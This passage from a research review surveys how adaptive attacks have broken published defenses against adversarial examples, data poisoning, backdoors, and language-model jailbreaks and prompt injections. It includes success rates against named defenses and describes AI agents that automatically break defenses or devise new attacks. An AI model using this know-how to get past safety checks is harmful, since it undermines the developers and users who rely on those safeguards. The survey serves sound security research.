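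Better testing didn't produce lasting defenses. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study failed, even though their designers had tested most of them with adaptive attacks before publication. The study's abstract implies that all thirteen were tested this way, but Carlini (2020) notes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that three were not. So at least ten teams published a defense as robust after trying and failing to break it themselves.

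Many of these tests reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. MeCa's designers made the same mistake when they tested it against attacks built for other backdoor defenses. Carlini adds that the adversarial-example defenses mostly failed because of obfuscated gradients, although their designers had argued at length that the gradients weren't obfuscated.

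Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenses' designers had tried. One effective attack on defenses that detect adversarial examples was to alter an image until its latent representation matched that of an ordinary image from another class. Qi and colleagues' later attacks on latent filters worked for a similar reason.

They selected the thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. The attacks reduced most of the defended models to the accuracy of an undefended or simpler baseline. The designers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

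### Standard attacks and defenses that change at test time

A shared attack suite can save each defense designer from writing a good attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines several attacks that run without manual tuning, and it became a common test for adversarial-example defenses. Its gradient-based attacks are computed afresh for each model, unlike most attacks in backdoor benchmarks, but they don't account for how a particular defense works.

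The RobustBench benchmark relies on standardized tests, so it doesn't accept models that lack usable gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization while classifying an image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied nine defenses of the last kind. Some clean up each image before classifying it, and others adjust the model to suit the image.

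The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was too high for all nine defenses, by between 5 and 52 percentage points. Four defenses made an already robust model slightly worse, and one had no effect. The other four improved models that had little or no robustness. Robust accuracy stayed below 13% with three of these, but the fourth raised it from 0% to 33.7%, a substantial gain, though less than adversarial training achieves. The defenses also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower.

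One of the nine defenses shows how AutoAttack can give misleading results. The defense's designers used AutoAttack to create adversarial examples for an ordinary robust model, then tested their defense on them. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and it usually failed on the robust model, so most of the test images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% with this method. When they used images altered to be as harmful as possible, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the model without the defense.

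### Broken defenses since 2024

Leading conferences have continued to publish flawed defenses. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes one with a reported accuracy of over 60% on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by half the brightness range. That accuracy is impossible, because such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and no model can then get more than about 10% right. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers revised the defense twice, and he broke each revision by changing one more line.

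Carlini says he has broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. This count adds little to the studies above, because he co-wrote three of them, and the defenses broken in those three (ten, seven and thirteen) already total thirty.

Defenses for language models have followed the same pattern. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is a command that an outsider hides in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past all of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%. Most of the twelve had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations.

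The twelve covered four approaches:

- **Special instructions.** Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive ones exceeded 95% against both.
- **Training on known attacks.** MetaSecAlign's ASR rose from 2% to 96%, and Circuit Breakers' reached 100%.
- **Separate detectors.** Three of the four let more than 90% of adaptive attacks through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let 71% through.
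- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares what it does. Attackers reached 76% without knowing about this check and 95% when they knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded on every task, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The researchers set no limit on computing power and gave some attackers feedback, such as a detector's confidence score, so a real attacker might find these defenses harder to beat.

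*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight of the prompt-injection defenses it tested.

Adversarial training is the main empirical defense for images that has survived. Nasr and colleagues write that it gives meaningful robustness only if the developer computes new attacks during training, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks fails, as it did for the language models. Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Their version also creates its attacks during training, and it is one of the few poisoning defenses that haven't been broken. Certified defenses come with proofs, so the break studies didn't test them.

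### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to fit its defense. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could devise such attacks. They gave AI agents the code of 51 published defenses against adversarial examples and counted an attack as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

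The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, so much of the difficulty seems to have come from messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

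The 21% figure is weak evidence of how many of the defenses are sound. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and an agent that can't get the code to run hasn't tested the defense. The successes also need checking, because some implementations were simplified or may have had poor settings, and the researchers warn against treating them as definitive breaks. But the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense for the models tested. At that price, an attack is worth trying even if it will probably fail, so agents could eventually test defenses that human experts would never get to.

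Agents have since begun to design attack methods as well as apply them. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attacks on language models and asked them to invent better ones. The new methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against a safety model from OpenAI, they reached an ASR of up to 80% on harmful requests held back for testing, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. The paper proposes testing every defense against at least this kind of automated attack. Nobody seems to have run a similar study of poisoning defenses.

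### Both records side by side

The table combines these studies with the targeted attacks on poisoning and backdoor defenses. It leaves out re-tests with existing attacks and designers' tests of their own defenses. "Within" means defeated within the defense's threat model, and "stronger" means defeated under a stronger one.

| Study | Target | Attacked | Defeated | Attacker's powers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
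| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Adversarial-example detectors | 10 | 10 | Sees model and detector | Within, if the detector was meant to stop informed attackers |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | Adversarial-example defenses | 9 | 7 (one partly) | Sees everything but random choices | Within |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Adversarial-example defenses | 13 | 13 | Sees the model | Within |
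| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | Defenses that change at test time | 9 | 9 | Sees everything but random choices | Within |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses | 12 | 12 | Ranges from queries to full access | Mostly within |
| Koh and colleagues, 2018 | Outlier filters | 5 | 5 (on text) | Adds up to 3% poison, knows test data | Within |
| Suciu and colleagues, 2018 | RONI, tRONI | 2 | 2 | Adds correctly labeled poison | Unclear, since the test changed RONI |
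| Tang and colleagues, 2019 | Activation Clustering | 1 | 1 | Only poisons data | Within |
| Tan and Shokri, 2019 | Latent filters | 2 | 2 | Trains the model | Stronger |
| Baruch and colleagues; Fang and colleagues; Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2019–2021 | Federated learning rules | 6 | 6 | Controls 20% to 24% of clients | Within |
| Qi and colleagues, 2022 | Latent filters | 4 | 4 | Only poisons data | Within |
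| Qiu and colleagues, 2022 | ABS (scanner) | 1 | 1 | Trains the model | Within |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2022 | Graph defenses | 7 | 7 | Changes some links, knows the model | Within |
| Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023 | Anti-Backdoor Learning, DBD | 2 | 2 | Only poisons data | Within |
| Min and colleagues, 2024 | Backdoor repairs | 5 | 5 | Retrains the repaired model | Stronger |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | Backdoor repairs | 6 | Unclear | Sees or queries the repaired model | Stronger |
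| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model detectors | 3 | 3 | Trains the model | Within |
| Xu and Koffas, 2025 | Backdoor repairs and scanners | 13 | 13 | Trains the model | Within, for most models from strangers |

The first four studies defeated 39 of the 41 adversarial-example defenses they attacked. The poisoning and backdoor studies defeated nearly all of the about 45 defenses they attacked, counting each defense once although several appear in more than one row. The share of attacked defenses that were defeated is almost the same in the two fields.

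The totals do not account for differences in how thoroughly the defenses were attacked. Most of the adversarial-example defenses faced an attack designed for them individually. Of the 45 poisoning and backdoor defenses, 25 protect against backdoors in ordinary classifiers or language models, and 13 of those 25 fell to a single attack, Grond, which requires the attacker to control training. Only six fell within their threat model to an attacker who only poisons data: Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE, Anti-Backdoor Learning and DBD. By this narrower measure, backdoor defenses have far fewer public breaks.

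### How many defenses has anyone attacked?

A high success rate among attacked defenses is weak evidence about the rest if researchers choose targets they expect to beat. They have a reason to do so. Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain that academics seldom regard breaking one defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to present a flaw that defeats many at once. If a third of all defenses were sound, and experts could usually recognize them by reading the papers, attackers would avoid those defenses and their studies would still report success rates near 100%.

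The way each study chose its targets therefore matters. The ICLR 2018 study is the most informative because it covered nearly every eligible paper at one conference, and it also had the lowest success rate, at seven of nine. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited selection bias by fixing their list of graph defenses in advance. Tramèr and colleagues' selection may partly have had the opposite effect, because they skipped defenses they expected to fail for the same reason as one already on their list. Their thirteen may therefore represent a larger number of broken defenses.

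To build *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched ten years of papers on the preprint server arXiv and found 1,652 that might propose an adversarial-example defense. After removing near-duplicates and papers without public code, they had 211 definite defenses. The total is probably between these two numbers, because the search filter was set to let in many false matches and the 211 exclude defenses without public code. The 41 defenses in the four break studies would then be roughly 2% to 19% of the total.

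Abad and colleagues counted 183 backdoor defense papers, nearly all from nine conferences. Even if all 25 attacked defenses came from those papers, they would make up only about 14%, and the literature outside those conferences is large. For graph defenses, the share is also 14%, or seven of 49.

These estimates are too rough to show which field has tested more of its defenses, but they do show that the break studies covered only a minority of published defenses in each field. Counting individual attack papers would raise the shares tested somewhat, and an attack on one defense often works on close relatives. Still, 39 defeats in 41 attempts do not establish that 95% of all adversarial-example defenses are broken, and the backdoor results cannot be extended to all backdoor defenses either.

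### The 2020 prediction

In 2020, Gao, Doan and colleagues predicted in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that backdoor research, like research on adversarial examples, would be a "continuous arms race" in which attackers who knew about a new defense would soon break it, unless it came with a proof. As evidence, they named four defenses that attackers had already evaded: Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, STRIP and Neural Cleanse.

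The evidence against the two filters, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, was weaker than it looked because the attackers had controlled training, which neither filter claims to withstand. The review itself classifies both as defenses against poisoned data. Tang and colleagues had already found an attack on Activation Clustering that required only poisoned data, but the convincing evidence against Spectral Signatures came in 2022, when Qi and colleagues defeated both filters by poisoning data alone.

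The review compares 27 defenses, and the prediction applies to the 25 that are not certified. At least nine of these have failed against an attacker who designed the backdoor to escape detection or removal. The nine are the four already named, plus SCAn, Fine-Pruning, TABOR, ABS and NIC, which the review describes as easy for adaptive attacks to evade. None of the studies in the table targeted the other 16, although one of those defenses, the scanner MNTD, later failed on re-test.

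The prediction was therefore largely right about what happens when someone attacks a backdoor defense, but the attacks came later than predicted. The ICLR 2018 defenses lasted only months. Spectral Signatures lasted about four years against attackers who only poison data, and ABS lasted about three years before Qiu and colleagues defeated it. Nasr and colleagues see the same trend in both fields, citing Qi and colleagues on backdoors and Fang and colleagues on poisoning, but give no figures for how common such breaks are.

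## Why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken

The targeted studies found only six backdoor defenses that an attacker could break by poisoning data alone, within the defense's threat model. Either poisoning defenses are strong or few people have seriously attacked them. Six may also be an undercount, because many failures appear only in the results tables of papers about new attacks.

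### Failures that nobody announces

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, present a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger is a faint, fixed pattern over the whole image. With 20 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, it reached an attack success rate of 95.7%. The same pattern succeeded on clean models only 5.2% of the time, so nearly all the effect comes from the backdoor. They then ran the attack against 19 published defenses without tailoring it to any of them, reporting seven in the main text and 12 in an appendix.

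| Type of defense | Defenses | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training or repair | Anti-Backdoor Learning, ESTI, FT-SAM, ANP, D3 | ASR stayed between 94.8% and 97.6% |
| Filters for training data | Spectral Signatures, PoisonSpot, ASSET, FLARE, CT | Found 0% to 25% of the poisoned images |
| Scanners for backdoored models or classes | Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF, MM-BD, DeBackdoor, Beatrix, SCAn, BARBIE | Six missed the backdoor, and BARBIE flagged 2% of backdoored models |
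| Input screening | FREAK, IBD-PSC | Caught 49% and 3% of triggered inputs |

None of the 19 defenses reliably stopped the attack. FREAK did best, but it also wrongly flagged 14% of clean inputs. The paper's abstract names none of these defenses and says only that the attack "remains effective against state-of-the-art backdoor defenses". To find out whether PoisonSpot still works, a reader would have to find the right table in a paper about an attack.

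Targeted studies had already defeated seven of the 19. If the other 12 count as broken, the number of backdoor defenses defeated in classifiers and language models rises from 25 to 37. The number defeated by a poison-only attacker rises from six to 22.

These results probably shouldn't all count as breaks. The attack wasn't designed to beat any of these defenses, so the results are closest to failures on re-test. Some designers also never claimed that their defenses handled this case. The 20 poisoned images are 0.4% of their class, and at that share the Spectral Signatures proof requires the poisoned and clean groups to be about 39*σ* apart. Neural Cleanse looks for small patches. PoisonSpot's failure is harder to excuse, because it was built specifically for clean-label backdoors.

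These results have also been checked less than those of a dedicated break study. Tramèr and colleagues got nearly all the defenses' designers to confirm their breaks. Tables in attack papers usually lack such confirmation, and the researchers testing the defenses have an interest in seeing them fail. Papers on adversarial examples contain similar tables, so a full count would raise the totals in both fields. The six known cases are therefore an undercount, but nobody seems to have collected the tables needed to estimate by how much.

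### When 10% and 90% are both correct

In an invented example, researchers have published 180 poisoning defenses. Other researchers seriously attack 20 of them, and 18 fall. The share of defenses that someone has publicly broken is

(share attacked) × (share of attacked defenses that fall) = 20/180 × 18/20 = 10%.

Of the poisoning defenses tested, 90% failed, but a reader who sees only that 10% of all defenses have been broken might conclude that they usually work. The true share of weak defenses depends on how many of the 160 that nobody attacked would also fail.

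| If this share of the 160 would also fall | Weak defenses | Share of all 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10% |
| Half | 98 | 54% |
| 90%, as among those tested | 162 | 90% |
| All | 178 | 99% |

Suppose another field also has 180 defenses, but researchers attack 100 of them and break 90. It has five times as many public breaks as the first field, but the same failure rate among tested defenses.

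Fewer poisoning defenses may have been broken because researchers attacked a smaller share of them or because a smaller share of the attacks succeeded. The first would happen if attacks required more resources, and the second if the defenses were more robust. In the studies of real defenses, researchers in both fields broke almost everything they attacked. This suggests that the main difference is in the number of serious attacks, unless poisoning researchers were better at picking easy targets.

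### Each trial means training a model

An attacker using adversarial examples against an image classifier can see at once whether a change to the image helped. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says a careful attack makes about 1,000 such changes, which takes a minute or two for a model of reasonable size. An attacker testing a poisoning defense has to train a model to find out whether the poison worked. Training with the defense by Geiping and colleagues took 40 minutes, so 1,000 trials would take about 28 days on the same hardware.

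Attackers avoid most of these trials by optimizing the poison on a surrogate model, but that is also slow. Yang, Huang and colleagues timed six such attacks, and preparing the poison generally took 1,000 to 100,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 28 hours), not counting the time to train the victim's model. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that effective and stealthy poisoning requires a computationally demanding optimization that may not scale to large models.

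The defenses can also take a lot of computing to run. PoisonSpot needed over 100 gigabytes of memory on CIFAR-10, so Yang, Huang and colleagues couldn't run it on IN-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. They also tested BARBIE only on CIFAR-10, using 200 clean models and 20 backdoored ones. The re-test by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, even though they didn't tailor any attack to a defense.

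But *Checkerboard* is also evidence against this explanation. Preparing its poison took less than a tenth of a second, and the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card. Finding an attack by trial and error takes too much compute, but testing a good idea about a defense's weak point may take only a few training runs. Limited compute also can't explain why many designers skipped an adaptive test, since they had already trained many models to test their own defense.

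### Designers and attackers disagree about the rules

Most adversarial-example defenses for images assume similar threat models. Poisoning researchers have to specify much more, including how much data the attacker controls, who chooses the labels, who trains the model, and whether the defender has clean data. Abad and colleagues used different threat models in their experiments because each defense came with its own assumptions.

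This gives the designer of a broken defense more ways to dispute the result. For example, a designer could object that Koh and colleagues let their attacker see the test set. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues criticize one attack that requires control of the entire training set.

Such disputes affect how people grade a break, but they don't prevent researchers from publishing it. Tan and Shokri published their attack on two latent filters even though it required the attacker to control training. Researchers quickly broke the federated learning rules, which came with precise claims, so precise claims do seem to attract attackers. Vague claims may therefore have reduced the number of attacks, but there is little direct evidence of this.

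### Weak attacks make defenses look finished

Other researchers have little reason to re-examine a defense that stopped every attack in its paper, even if those attacks were weak. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) points out that some early attackers chose their poison as if no defender existed. The distance filter proposed in response worked only against that poison, which was easy to detect. Abad and colleagues write that the vast majority of backdoor defenses were tested only against attacks that change labels, mostly with simple, visible patches. They exaggerate elsewhere in their introduction, so "vast majority" may be too strong.

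An attack can also fail because of the settings it is tested with. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested seven older clean-label attacks with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images each, and none had an attack success rate above 10.2%. One of them, SIG, had a success rate of 0.4%, but it reached 92.5% with 500 images and its published settings.

Carlini suspects that even the best attacks on language models are still inefficient. He says in the interview that they currently need about 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens out of a trillion. If an attacker really had to control a thousandth of the data to teach a model one thing, he argues, the model could learn only about a thousand things. The analogy is rough because a backdoor differs from an ordinary fact, but it suggests that stronger attacks are possible.

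Poisoning also has no standard attack suite like AutoAttack, but this can't explain much of the difference in public breaks, because researchers had already broken many adversarial-example defenses before AutoAttack existed. Weak tests let bad defenses get published, which should make successful attacks easier. They can therefore explain a shortage of breaks only if few people try to break the defenses.

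### A few people do most of the breaking

In the interview, Carlini says that his papers probably contain more breaks of adversarial-example defenses for image classifiers than everyone else's combined. He attributes this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to it before others do. He can also work quickly because he has a long list of past failures to compare a new defense with. He broke the 2024 defense with the impossible accuracy in an hour or two.

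If one person accounts for most of the breaks in a field, that person's interests may partly explain why the number of breaks differs between fields. Poisoning researchers also have fewer past breaks to learn from. And they can get credit for a new attack by showing that it evades many defenses, without studying any of them closely, as the *Checkerboard* table illustrates.

The objection to this explanation is that poisoning has plenty of capable attackers, including Carlini and Tramèr, who have also broken defenses against adversarial examples. Specialists may also have tried to break poisoning defenses and given up, and failed attempts rarely lead to papers. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there have been few adaptive attacks on poisoning defenses and that knowledge of the defenses' limits is therefore "rather narrow".

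### Guarantees take some targets away

No attack can break a certified defense within its guarantee, so certified defenses reduce the share of poisoning defenses that can be broken. Goldblum and colleagues mention a related protection, differentially private training, which limits how much a few examples can influence the model. Researchers developed it to protect privacy, and Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, note that its privacy guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented.

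Certified defenses are too rare to explain why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken. Only two of the 27 defenses in the 2020 review by Gao, Doan and colleagues were certified. There are also certified defenses against adversarial examples, and the break studies left those out too.

### The attacker has to move first

Poisoning may also be easier to defend against. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-developed argument for this, based on two privacy tools. Fawkes, which has been downloaded over 500,000 times, and LowKey make faint changes to photographs before people post them online. A facial recognition system trained on these photographs should then fail to recognize the person in an unaltered picture. In poisoning terms, the person is the attacker and the company that trains the system is the defender.

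Once the company has copied a photograph, the person can't change it. The company can choose its training method afterwards and try again whenever a better one appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game with many rounds:

1. In each round, the person posts new photographs, altered with the best tool available at the time.
2. The company adds them to its collection and may train on all the photographs it has or only some of them.
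3. If the company finds a method that resists the tools used up to round *j*, it trains only on photographs from those rounds and ignores newer ones.

Once a company has a training method that works despite the poison in the photographs it has collected, it can keep recognizing the person for years, because faces change slowly. The poison therefore has to work against every future training method. There is no arms race, because a better poisoning tool doesn't protect photographs that were already collected.

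With adversarial examples, the developer releases a model and the attacker studies it before choosing an input. Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, says in the interview that going second gives attackers a large advantage. He thinks defense may be a little easier than attack when the poisoner has to go first, but he isn't sure.

Goodfellow and Papernot also argue that adversarial examples are hard to defend against because the model has to be right on every possible input. A filter for training data only has to be right about one dataset. But a defender who wants to rule out backdoors in a finished model still has to consider every possible trigger.

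Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools against two kinds of company, using photographs of 530 celebrities. The first kind knows which tools people use, runs them on other people's photographs, and trains a model to treat the altered and original versions alike. Before this training, the model misidentified people who used the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who didn't. Afterwards, the tools gave no protection. A separate detector found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

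The second kind of company knows nothing about the tools and just waits for better models. An updated version of Fawkes protected people completely against the model it targeted but failed against a newer one, MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. However, MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so these results mainly show that the poison didn't work on models it wasn't designed for.

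Another experiment is better evidence that waiting helps. Adversarial examples that fooled four leading image models of 2015 also worked well on other models from that time, but hardly at all on later ones. The comparison is indirect because the experiment didn't test poisoning.

### How far the argument applies to backdoors

People who use Fawkes can't control the picture that a security camera takes, but a backdoor attacker controls the triggered input and can adjust the attack after training. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested a defender who knows their trigger pattern and subtracts it from every input. This reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 50.0%, but doubling the trigger's strength at test time raised it to 89.2% without any change to the poison.

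Blurring the images worked better, reducing the attack success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10. The researchers raised it back to between 51% and 71%, or above 98% with a stronger trigger at test time, but they had to use a coarser pattern and 100 poisoned images instead of 20. A real attacker would have needed to make those changes before the defender collected the data. The defender therefore benefited from choosing a defense after the data was poisoned, even though the attacker could still adjust the trigger at test time.

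Waiting for better methods is also less attractive to most defenders than to a facial recognition company, which can try again next year with the same photographs if it fails to identify someone this year. A bank with a backdoored model may lose money before anyone finds a better defense, and a spam filter can't rely on old data because spam changes. And backdoor attackers don't usually publish a tool that defenders can use to generate practice examples.

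Attackers can also hedge. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) suggests poisoning small portions of a dataset in different ways, which would make the dataset harder to defend. Either the attacker or the defender may move first. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) considers both orders realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning. A developer who uses the same published defense every time new data arrives has in effect moved first.

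The argument doesn't explain why fewer published defenses have been broken, mainly because researchers who attack one always read the paper before they prepare the poison and train the model. Qi and colleagues did this when they broke four latent filters. The argument does give a good reason to think that some real systems are safer than adaptive tests suggest, especially if the developer chooses a defense after collecting the data.

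### Can poison be both hidden and durable?

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that using more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. A defender who tries both detection and repair therefore leaves the attacker few options. The same trade-off would apply to attacks on published defenses.

To test this, they built a detector and a repair method. The repair pushes the model's latent representations away from those of the original model while preserving accuracy on trusted images. It removed the backdoors planted by all the poisoning attacks they tested, including Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. The trusted images amounted to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. An attacker who could edit the model's parameters largely avoided the trade-off, which fits the theoretical results on undetectable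 backdoors.

However, none of these poisoning attacks was designed to beat the new defenses, and other results contradict the trade-off. Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors planted with a lot of poison but often failed to remove those planted with little. The *Checkerboard* backdoor, which used only 20 poisoned images, evaded the scanners and also survived repair. On present evidence, the trade-off is not a general rule, though it may still hold for Lukas and Kerschbaum's own defenses, which weren't among the 19 in that test.

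### What would settle the question

The most useful test would be to attack a random sample of defenses. Researchers could draw 20 from the 183 that Abad and colleagues listed, spend the same amount of time on each, and publish every result. If they broke 18, a similar effort would probably break between 68% and 99% of the whole list, and lack of testing would be the better explanation for the shortage of published breaks. If they broke only five, the range would be about 9% to 49%, which would be evidence of real robustness.

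A failed attack is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into it. Researchers would need to record their working hours and computing time, and check that the poison worked on an undefended model. If more defenses broke each time the attackers got another month, the remaining ones would probably break with more time too. If several independent teams tried and failed to break the same defense, that would be much better evidence that it works.

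If the computation needed for retraining is the main obstacle to breaking poisoning defenses, defenses that run quickly on small datasets should be broken more often than those that need more computation, and breaks should become more common as computing gets cheaper. Having the same experts spend equal time attacking poisoning defenses and adversarial-example defenses could test whether a shortage of specialists matters.

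Testing whether the order of moves matters would take a different experiment. One group of attackers would submit poisoned datasets before the organizers picked a defense at random, and another group would know the defense in advance. A much lower attack success rate in the first group would show that committing early handicaps attackers. Researchers could also store today's poisoned datasets and train on them with later methods, which would be a more direct test of how much the model trainer gains by waiting than the experiments with Fawkes and LowKey were.
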